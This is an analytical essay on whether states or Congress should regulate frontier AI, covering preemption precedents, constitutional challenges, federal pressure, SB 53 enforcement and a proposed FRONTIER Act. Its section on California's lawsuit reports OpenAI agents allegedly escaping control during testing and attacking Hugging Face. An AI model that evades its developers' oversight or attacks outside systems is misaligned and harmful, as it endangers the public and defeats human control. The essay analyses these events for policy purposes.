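The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the EPA in charge of chemicals but made it hard for the agency to restrict them. Perkins Coie's *Implications of New Lautenberg Act's Sweeping Changes* says that many states used the act's weak preemption clause to regulate or ban chemicals themselves, and that manufacturers began to worry about having to follow different rules in different places. The American Chemistry Council's *2016 Amendments to TSCA*, a fact sheet from the industry's trade association, gives much the same account of what led Congress to pass the Lautenberg Act in 2016. State laws appear to have given the industry a reason to accept a stronger federal regulator.

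In return, Congress limited new state rules. Once the EPA defines the scope of a risk evaluation, states can't impose new restrictions on that chemical until the evaluation ends or 30 months pass, whichever comes first. Farella Braun + Martel's *Unraveling the Toxic Substances Control Act Reform Bill* explains that if the agency then decides the chemical poses no unreasonable risk, its decision overrides conflicting state laws.

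But Congress spared much existing state law. According to K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016), states could keep enforcing restrictions they had imposed before April 22, 2016. They could also take new action under laws in effect on August 31, 2003, including California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about certain toxic chemicals. State laws that only require disclosure of chemicals survived too. States that had acted early therefore kept more authority than those that had waited.

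The limits have also taken effect slowly. Bloomberg Law's *TSCA Preemption* (2017) predicted that the EPA would work through thousands of chemicals no more than about 20 at a time. Toxic-Free Future, an advocacy group, thinks the act took too much power from the states, but its *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (updated in 2026) still says states can lead on many chemicals and perhaps most.

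| Field | Early state action | Spread | Later state laws | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches | California, 2002 | All 50 states by 2018 | Mostly stronger | Passed no general law |
| Consumer privacy | California, 2018 | 23 or 24 states by mid-2026 | Mostly weaker than California's, though several states have since strengthened theirs | Had passed no general law by mid-2026 |
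| Car emissions | California, 1960s | More than a dozen states adopted California's standards | Stronger until 2025 | Voided three waivers in 2025 |
| Chemical safety | Various states, including California in 1986 | Many states | More restrictions before 2016, limited since | Strengthened federal rules and restricted new state ones in 2016 |

Congress overrode states in the two fields where states had restricted what companies could sell, but it left chemical disclosure laws alone. This suggests that k, the chance that an enacted rule survives, is lower for a standard than for a disclosure rule. Two cases can't establish that, and the SECURE Data Act would override milder laws too.

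### Studies of how states copy each other

Most older research on how policies spread recorded only whether and when each state adopted one, so it couldn't distinguish a legislature that copied its neighbour from one that copied a lobbyist's draft. The political scientist Joshua Jansa and a colleague therefore compared the wording of state laws with that of other states' laws and interest groups' model bills, and mapped the similarities as a network. Their main finding is the title of their summary, *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*. Virginia's privacy law fits this pattern. Similar wording shows that a legislature copied a text but not why, and a legislator with few staff may do so mainly to save time.

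California persuaded other states to take up privacy legislation but not to adopt its terms. *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, a 2021 law review article by Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran that Francis cites, compared proposed state bills with California's law and concluded that the states were responding more to California than to Europe's privacy regulation. Yet the laws that states went on to enact used Washington's framework. If California enacts a release standard for AI, other states could again follow with different terms, because companies could offer the next state a milder version.

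The best comparable evidence on AI comes from *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), which used text comparison on 1,804 state and federal AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Only a handful each year resembled a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group. Bills resembling a model bill from Workday, a software company, were much less common in 2025 than in 2024. About 30 percent of all the bills focused on setting up task forces. The data stop before California enacted SB 53, so they can't show how frontier laws spread, but they do show that states don't always keep using a model bill once it has circulated.

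### How frontier AI differs

A data breach law applies to almost any organisation that keeps customer records, while the main duties in frontier AI laws fall on a handful of developers. In most states, few local businesses would have to comply with a frontier AI law, so legislators have less to fear from voting for one. This should help disclosure rules spread. For stricter rules the effects are mixed, because each developer would bear a large share of the cost and so has a strong reason to fight them, but a state could supervise a few companies with a small staff. A regulator responsible for thousands of chemicals cannot do that.

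Geography makes California less likely to set a standard for AI than it was for cars. The big American carmakers were based in Michigan, so California's early exhaust rules mostly burdened companies from elsewhere, while Californians got the cleaner air. Most leading AI developers are based in California, and a safer model protects people everywhere, so the state would risk more of its own economy for a smaller share of the benefit. Illinois or New York has less to lose, but Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act shows that a governor outside California may be just as cautious.

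The harms from frontier AI are also mostly in the future. People could see smog, and they received letters when their data was stolen, so legislators who voted for tougher rules could point to harm that had already happened. The AI incidents of 2026 have given them something similar, but there is no known mass-casualty event caused by a frontier model. That makes safety standards harder to pass but hardly affects disclosure rules, since uncertainty is a good reason to ask for more information. It also makes breach laws a poor example to follow, because states could strengthen them after each large breach, whereas the first serious failure of a frontier model might kill many people.

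The speed of AI development is harder to score. Breach notification laws took 16 years to reach every state, while three states enacted frontier AI laws within ten months. New capabilities give legislators reasons to act each year, which raises p, but they also make fixed rules go out of date sooner. California could sensibly set a 2035 target for cars because manufacturers plan years ahead, but a test score written into an AI statute in 2027 might be useless by 2029. Fast change also makes delay more harmful. Privacy advocates could wait several years for New Jersey to improve its law, whereas a three-year federal freeze could outlast several generations of models.

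### Disclosure spreads easily, but standards need an agency

On balance, these differences make disclosure rules more likely to spread and the spread of standards less certain, and the four histories support the same conclusion. Every state eventually required breach notices, and a legislature can copy such a rule without employing anyone who understands network security. A legislature could likewise copy level 1 and 2 rules for frontier AI without technical experts, because the developer writes the technical content.

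The evidence on technical standards comes mainly from cars. California had a huge market and an expert agency to write the standards, and smaller states could adopt them without hiring engineers. A legislature can ban a named chemical, or the sale of health data, without a large technical staff. But an inspector can't identify an "unreasonably dangerous model" without a test, so somebody has to design one, choose the passing score, and change both as models improve.

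California has the market but no AI equivalent of the Air Resources Board yet. Its Government Operations Agency is writing criteria for outside verifiers, which is a much smaller task. But the state can build an agency fairly quickly. Voters created its privacy agency in 2020, two years after the original privacy law, and the agency has since issued extensive regulations. If California's 2027 bills call for state standards, the amount of money they provide for technical staff will be an early sign of whether other states will have standards to copy.

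## Court challenges, federal pressure and enforcement

A state that sets a safety standard has to defend it in court, resist federal pressure to drop it and find people to enforce it. How well the state does these things determines k, the chance that an enacted rule survives and keeps constraining companies, in the estimate p × k × v. The main recent court fights over state AI laws have concerned discrimination and sexual images, so a forecast for frontier safety rules has to start from older constitutional cases.

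### The limit on burdening interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts infer that this power also limits state laws, even when Congress has not acted. Courts almost always strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states. If a law treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike, courts apply the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) and strike it down only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

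Companies used to argue for a stricter rule, under which a state law was invalid if its practical effect was to control business elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small enclosures, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to rebuild their barns or give up a huge market. The justices agreed that this effect alone didn't make the law invalid, but they were divided on the balancing test. Five voted to dismiss the challenge. Six said the test could still apply to laws like this one, and four of those six thought the producers had described a burden serious enough for the case to continue.

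*Ross* helps states that want to regulate frontier AI. A California release standard would affect the whole country, as the pork rule did, because developers normally sell one model everywhere. xAI nevertheless made the older argument against Colorado's AI law, objecting that it covered any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI also argued that the law failed the balancing test. Since *Ross*, the balancing argument is the stronger of the two.

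A disclosure duty should pass that test easily, because Northlight, the invented developer, can post one safety framework for every state. A yearly audit costs more, but not much for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The burden would become harder to defend if ten states each required a different audit.

A shutdown order is the most vulnerable to this objection. If Illinois ordered Northlight to switch off a model everywhere, hospitals in Texas might lose a tool they depend on. The Court in *Ross* distinguished the pork rule from laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions between people with no connection to the state. An order to stop serving Illinois users would be easier to defend in court, but it would do little against a model attacking computers from a server in Virginia. California is better placed because most leading developers are based there, so it would often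 be ordering a local company to stop local activity. The benefit of stopping an imminent catastrophe is also very large, if officials have good evidence of one.

Congress can remove the commerce objection by clearly authorising state laws that burden trade. A federal floor that expressly preserved stricter state rules could therefore make those rules easier to defend in court than if Congress did nothing.

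### The limit on compelled speech

Congress can't waive the First Amendment, which protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. Courts do let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their own products, under a lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). But if a law makes a company state opinions or speak on a contested subject, judges usually apply strict scrutiny. The state must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules pass. California lost a Supreme Court case of this kind in 2018, over notices it required pregnancy centres to post.

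Two 2024 decisions on California's platform laws by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, come closer to AI. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses, before launching a feature that children were likely to use, to report how it might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. The court found this requirement probably unconstitutional because it made companies give opinions on a controversial subject and act as censors for the state. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required large social networks to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they dealt with posts in each. The court blocked that requirement too, because the answers would reveal a company's views on contested political questions.

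SB 53's safety framework is uncomfortably similar to the report on risks to children, since it also makes a company describe a risk and explain what it is doing about it. California's best reply is that the platform laws concerned lawful speech, so asking a company about risk meant asking which speech it disapproved of, while frontier laws concern weapons, hacking and loss of control. Drug and car manufacturers routinely tell regulators about the hazards of their products, and people don't regard those disclosures as political statements.

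How well that reply works depends on how the duty is worded. Northlight would be stating a fact if it had to publish that its model raised amateurs' scores on a laboratory-planning test from 20 to 45 percent, but something closer to an opinion if it had to say whether the remaining danger is acceptable. A rule that requires companies to disclose specific test results may therefore be easier to defend in court than one that asks for a general account of how they approach risk, although companies would probably dislike it more.

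An audit mainly requires Northlight to open its records, which isn't speech. The speech problem arises when the company has to publish the findings. A report that Northlight tested for three days after promising two weeks is factual. If the law required the auditor to judge whether two weeks was enough, the company would have to publish an opinion it might strongly reject.

A shutdown order may suppress speech rather than compel it. xAI argued in Colorado that its chatbot's output is expressive. On that view, an order to switch off a model resembles a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it, which courts hardly ever allow. A state could answer with *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, not because of the books. That precedent fits well if the order is meant to stop a model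 from attacking a power grid, but less well if it is meant to stop the model from explaining how to make a pathogen, because the danger then lies in what the model would tell people.

Companies would also object to losing a product before a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld orders that closed dangerous mines immediately, with prompt review afterwards. Under California's proposal, a shutdown would similarly come before review.

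| Duty | Commerce objection | First Amendment objection |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (level 1) | Weak, since one document serves every state | Serious, especially if the state asks for opinions about risk |
| Outside audit (level 3) | Modest, but greater if states impose different audits | Moderate, mainly over publishing the auditor's judgement |
| Standard set by the state (level 4) | Serious, though *Ross* helps the state | Depends on whether the standard limits what a model may tell users |
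| Shutdown order (level 5) | Strongest, if the order covers users in other states | No compelled speech, but a possible prior restraint |

The rules that legislatures find easiest to pass are therefore the most exposed to the compelled-speech objection. If a court struck down the disclosure duties in SB 53, a standard set by the state wouldn't necessarily be invalid too, but officials would lose much of the information they need to write one.

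### What Executive Order 14365 has achieved

The executive order of December 2025 put the federal government, a wealthy litigant, behind these arguments. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, names only Colorado's law, but it also directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That criterion could cover frontier safety laws.

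Attorney General Pam Bondi created the litigation task force on January 9, 2026. Her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), lists the same legal grounds as the order: interference with interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, and any other reason the attorney general judges a law to be unlawful. The task force can't void a law by itself. The Justice Department has to sue, or join somebody else's suit, and win. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) points out that earlier federal regimes that displaced state rules, such as airline deregulation, came from Congress.

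The Justice Department has not yet won a ruling in either of its two best-known interventions, one in Colorado and the other over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate parts to pictures of people. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the Minnesota ban took effect, and *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department filed in support of the company. On September 4 the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's litigation tracker entry, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, notes that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits. The ruling therefore does little to clarify what states may require. xAI has appealed.

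The federal government has also not yet carried out its financial threat. The order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for whatever is left of their share of BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme, after they have paid for building networks. About $21 billion remains. *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the agency running the programme still had to specify which states would lose access because of their AI laws. In early September the agency let states spend part of that money on a new round of network construction. At the end of the month it still had not issued guidance on other uses, and senators from both parties were pressing for it, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). New Hampshire alone had nearly $200 million waiting. The uncertainty may help the White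 House, because a governor who doesn't know which AI laws count as onerous has reason to avoid all of them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was supposed to issue a policy statement by March 2026. Its theory is that a developer violates the federal ban on deceiving consumers if it alters a model's truthful answers to comply with a state law and doesn't tell users. Under this theory, the developer can't obey both laws, so the federal one prevails. On July 1 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft that applied this reasoning to a law like Colorado's. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes that Colorado had already repealed its law.

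By late November the statement was still only a proposal, and even a final version wouldn't bind a court. The privacy group EPIC told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reports. The draft could still affect companies. Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly review of federal AI policy, warns that the FTC could pursue a developer for undisclosed changes to its model's output even if state law required them. But this deception theory applies poorly to frontier safety rules. Northlight doesn't deceive anyone by publishing a framework or letting in an auditor, and a model that openly refuses to explain how to make nerve gas isn't giving a false answer.

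Another part of the order bears more directly on laws like SB 53. It directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The chairman has 90 days to start that proceeding after the Commerce Department publishes its list, which was due by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). A state could argue that the commission lacks authority over AI developers because its main job is to regulate communications networks.

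The order may have influenced legislatures more than courts. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by July 1, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. The number of laws fell much less, from 121 to 109, and ten of the remaining 21 states were still in session. The new laws leaned towards child safety and data centres, which the order says Congress should leave to the states, but voter interest could also explain that. States without new AI laws had more broadband money at stake on average, $921 million against $742 million, as one would expect if the threat worked. But that group included California only because it had not yet passed its 2026 laws, and the pattern reversed when Brennen moved California to the other group.

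### How Colorado gave up its law before a judgment

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 covered systems that help decide whether someone gets a job, a loan, a school place or medical treatment. Developers and companies using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how people were treated based on race, sex or other protected traits. Companies using the systems also had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' impact every year. The Act did not address catastrophic risk, but its duty of care resembled the loose level 4 standard in SB 1047.

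The Act had few committed defenders at the top of the state's government. Governor Jared Polis signed it while stating his "reservations". Five other leading Democrats successfully pressed for a delay in 2025, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the Act and defend it in court. xAI quoted all of them in its complaint, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). The legislature moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026, and a working group convened by Polis proposed a revised version in March.

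xAI sued on April 9. It argued that the Act would force it to retrain or restrict its chatbot, Grok, to match Colorado's views on fairness, and that the disclosure duties compelled speech. On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026). Its claim was different. The Act told companies to avoid unintended discriminatory effects but exempted systems meant to increase diversity, and the department said this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, as CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reports. A rule on biological weapons would give the department no similar claim.

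On April 27 a magistrate judge put enforcement on hold at the request of both sides, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). Weiser agreed not to enforce the Act while xAI's request for an injunction was undecided, and xAI agreed to make that request only after the state had finished its rules or replaced the law. Tech Times describes the hold as a step in the law's collapse under legal pressure, but the judge had not found anything wrong with the Act.

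Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1 and passed it within eight days, by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1. Polis signed it on May 14. The new law removed the duty of care, the impact assessments and the compulsory risk-management programmes. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system contributed to a decision against them. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the compliance date. Colorado moved from roughly level 4 to level 1 without a court requiring the change.

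The lawsuits probably affected the timing and strength of Colorado's final deal more than the state's decision to retreat. Polis, Weiser and the working group already wanted changes before xAI sued. Minnesota faced the same company and the same Justice Department, but it defended its ban and kept it in force at least through the first round. This suggests that k depends heavily on whether a state's own leaders want the law. California would probably fight harder for a standard its governor had promised than Colorado did for a law Polis regretted signing.

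Each stage still lowers the odds. Suppose a state has an 80 percent chance of keeping a standard until judgment, courts then have a 70 percent chance of upholding it, and officials then have a 60 percent chance of enforcing it seriously. With these invented numbers, k is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 percent, even though the state is more likely than not to get through each stage.

### Enforcement in SB 53's first year

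SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but outsiders can learn little about how California is enforcing it. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services only has to publish a yearly summary without company names, starting in 2027. This secrecy encourages companies to report frankly and keeps dangerous details from becoming public, but it also prevents voters from knowing whether the regulator is active.

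The definition of a reportable incident may also have kept the number low. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was reported hurt in the July attack on Hugging Face, the most alarming AI incident of the year. California might still have been able to treat the attack as deception by the model against its developer, which counts without an injury, but OpenAI could have disputed that. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack under the state's AI safety law.

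In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A level 2 duty, which requires a company to follow its own framework, is hard to enforce when the company can plausibly defend its own reading of what it wrote.

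In November the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to implementing SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California as still deciding basic questions, such as which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort reports by urgency. They want the state to develop better ways of evaluating models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. They see SB 53 as a first step whose main purpose is to produce evidence for later rules. On that view, the law can succeed in a year without fines as long as it produces useful reports.

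One contributor, Cuéllar, co-led the expert group behind the approach. This makes the contributors' list of unfinished work more believable, since they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

Their later careers also illustrate the state's staffing problem. One contributor, Michael Chen, has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which shows the state can recruit specialists. But Cuéllar now works for Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. To set and update test scores, a state would need many people with such skills and would have to compete for them with companies that can pay far more. The office also handles fires, floods and earthquakes, so AI is only a small part of its work.

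### California's suit against OpenAI

The reported claims in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, a frontier developer, came from much older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint alleges deficient safety procedures, testing of a dangerous product without oversight and misleading statements, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

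The suit makes two legal claims. The first is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as safety. Bonta argues that careless testing created one. The second, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. On this claim, the state says that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

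The deception claim works like level 2, holding a company to what it told the public, so a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. The nuisance claim is closer to level 4, because a judge would decide how much care was enough. Nuisance claims are also less predictable. A California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court overturned a large opioid judgment based on nuisance in 2021.

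Bonta wants OpenAI to install monitoring systems, secure its testing environments and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) and Engadget. He also seeks $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If a court instead counted each misled customer as a violation, one million customers would bring the total to $2.5 billion. The court-ordered changes could matter more than either sum, since they would amount to safety requirements that OpenAI didn't write.

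OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. If its rivals have had similar failures, a judge may hesitate to call OpenAI's conduct unreasonable, though a whole industry can be careless. OpenAI will also find it hard to argue in its defence that the agents acted on their own, because a California statute in force since January bars that defence, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

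The case is good evidence that California will use the powers it has, because Bonta sued even though the state benefits financially from AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that these companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. But Bonta opened a formal investigation only in September, and according to his complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. A regulator with routine access to test records would have had more information from the start.

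Bonta can also hold OpenAI to a binding agreement. He signed it when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, and it requires, among other things, an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, as Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays from Politico. Other developers have made no such agreement with him, so the state can't easily do the same with them.

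### Would this kind of suit survive preemption?

Other states are using general law too. Florida sued OpenAI in June for deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, among other claims, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). None of these states has a frontier AI law, and their suits mostly concern harm to children and other users of ChatGPT. Attorneys general have shown similar interest in catastrophic risk, though. Pennsylvania's joined a coalition that demanded answers from OpenAI about the July attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding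 Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026).

The leading federal bills would leave generally applicable state law in place, but Supreme Court decisions suggest that this may not protect every suit brought under it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked ordinary injury claims, because a verdict can force a company to change its product just as a statute can. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a clause that expressly preserved injury claims did not save one that conflicted with a federal rule on airbags. Claims of deception have done better. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), the Court let smokers sue over "light" cigarettes despite a federal law that restricted state rules on cigarette advertising, because the duty not to deceive applies to everyone.

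California's deception claim would therefore probably survive a typical preemption clause. The nuisance claim is less likely to survive, particularly the request for secure testing environments and monitoring. OpenAI could argue that such an order regulates how it develops models, which the House proposals would bar states from doing. The statute that rules out autonomy as a defence is also vulnerable, because it applies only to AI.

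A state left with only general law could still punish a company that lied about its precautions or caused damage, but it would find it much harder to act before a release. If Northlight honestly published weak safeguards for a dangerous model, the state could not sue for deception, and the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that a risk that had not yet harmed anyone was already a nuisance. California filed its complaint four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Suing that late is tolerable after a computer intrusion but would be useless against a biological attack.

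## What state authority is worth in a bargain with Congress

Whether advocates of stronger rules should accept a federal ceiling depends on what Congress offers in return, and the offers of 2026 differ widely.

### Where the trade breaks even

For a substantive mandate, the expected loss from a ceiling is p × k × v, where p is the chance that the mandate would be enacted, k is the chance that it would then survive, and v is its benefit. The gain, F, is what the federal law adds to the state laws already on the books. A ceiling displaces those laws too, so a federal law that merely repeated them would have an F of zero. The trade is worthwhile when F is larger than p × k × v.

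To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a good state standard is worth 10 points of safety, k is 0.6 and F is 2.5. If p is 0.3, the ceiling removes 1.8 points and advocates gain 0.7 overall. If p is 0.6, it removes 3.6 points and they lose 1.1 overall. They break even when p is 2.5 ÷ (0.6 × 10), or about 0.42.

The result depends on k and on the assumption that the federal law does a quarter as much good as a state standard would. If k is 34 percent, as in the previous section's example, the break-even p rises to about 0.74. Someone who expects California to enact a standard could therefore still want to trade away state authority, because the standard may not survive in court or officials may not enforce it.

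The best argument for a low p is that states will only ever require transparency. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while bills close to industry practice became law. If that continues, advocates who accept a federal ceiling give up almost nothing. But CSIS's comparison stops in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and Becerra's promise of state standards. For 2027 to 2029, a p below 0.2 is hard to defend after those events, as is a p above 0.7, because sponsors have given up strong clauses so often. The break-even point lies well inside that range, so whether to accept an offer can depend on its details.

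### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying the average p by the average value of a standard can greatly understate the loss from a ceiling. States are most likely to act after something has gone badly wrong, which is also when a safety standard is worth most. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance of a calm few years, in which p is 0.2 and a standard is worth 5 points, and a 25 percent chance of alarming ones, in which p is 0.8 and a standard is worth 25. The average p is 0.35 and the average value is 10, so with k at 0.6 the loss seems to be 2.1 points and the trade looks worthwhile. Calculating the loss in each future and weighting it by its probability gives 3.45 points, which is too much for the trade to be worthwhile.

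This is the value of being able to act after a disaster. Lifting the ceiling would take another federal statute, though supporters of a trade can reply that Congress could enact one and that federal powers would also be worth more in alarming years. But four months after the July attack, Congress had still not enacted a frontier safety law, while California had a detailed plan for standards and shutdown orders.

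State authority also gives advocates leverage. Companies accept federal duties partly to escape state ones, as chemical manufacturers did before Congress reformed chemical safety law in 2016. Once Congress permanently bars stricter state rules, companies have less reason to accept further federal duties. If that leverage is worth 0.7 points, the break-even p in the example falls from 0.42 to 0.30.

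The leverage could also disappear if Congress blocked state laws and offered nothing in return, as the House tried to do in 2025. Advocates who had held out would then wish they had made a deal. Such a law looks less likely now that Democrats have won both houses.

Finally, states write drafts that Congress can copy. The House bill of July 2026 contains a yearly compliance audit whose terms closely follow the Illinois law, including the limits a company may place on the auditor's notes. The Illinois legislature had passed those terms less than two months earlier. A ceiling on state audits would end such experiments, leaving Congress to develop further improvements itself.

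### The June draft and its three-year freeze

The first serious offer of 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Bullock notes that the draft's definition of development included deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy, so the draft would have displaced a state release standard too.

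He also doubted that states could get around the clause by regulating sales instead. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. A ban on selling models because of how they were trained would probably fail for the same reason.

In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft also set aside $300 million over three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The transparency and audit duties would have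 expired along with the freeze unless Congress renewed them.

Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own frontier bill the White House opposed, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The freeze would also have covered the legislative sessions in which California is most likely to act. After it ended, a state would still have needed time to pass a law and write the standard, so it might not have had a standard in force until 2031.

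The best reply is that a time limit on the freeze preserves some leverage. Companies would again face the prospect of state rules when the freeze ended, which would give them a reason to negotiate a better federal law. The sponsors also argued for making a deal early, writing in a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". That argument was stronger before the midterms, but Democrats will still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

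Other Democrats rejected the draft the day it appeared. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, wrote in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock asked which bill did meet it. He thought most safety advocates would support or tolerate "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on a subject only where it imposes its own strong rules on that subject.

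### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The bill that followed came closer to a one-to-one trade. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The House referred it to committee the same day, and it will lapse in early January unless this Congress passes it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) offers much more than transparency. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could make it harder for a company to satisfy the law with a vague two-page framework. Developers would have to report a stolen model or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. Penalties would run to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million.

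The main duties would also depend partly on what a company spends, so a developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI development costs over three years would have to publish a framework, even though the three state laws would exempt it. But the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if companies learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to them.

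The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are *adequate* and report at least every six months. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If Northlight, the invented developer, had a model with $200 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $100 billion, so the model could pass.

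The bill also doesn't forbid Northlight from releasing a model that fails. Northlight would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would respond, and the government would then receive the verifier's opinion of that response. Unless the Commerce Department's regulations went further, Northlight could decline to follow the verifier's advice. The bill therefore goes further than level 3, which audits a company against its own promises, but not as far as level 4, which sets a standard the company has to meet.

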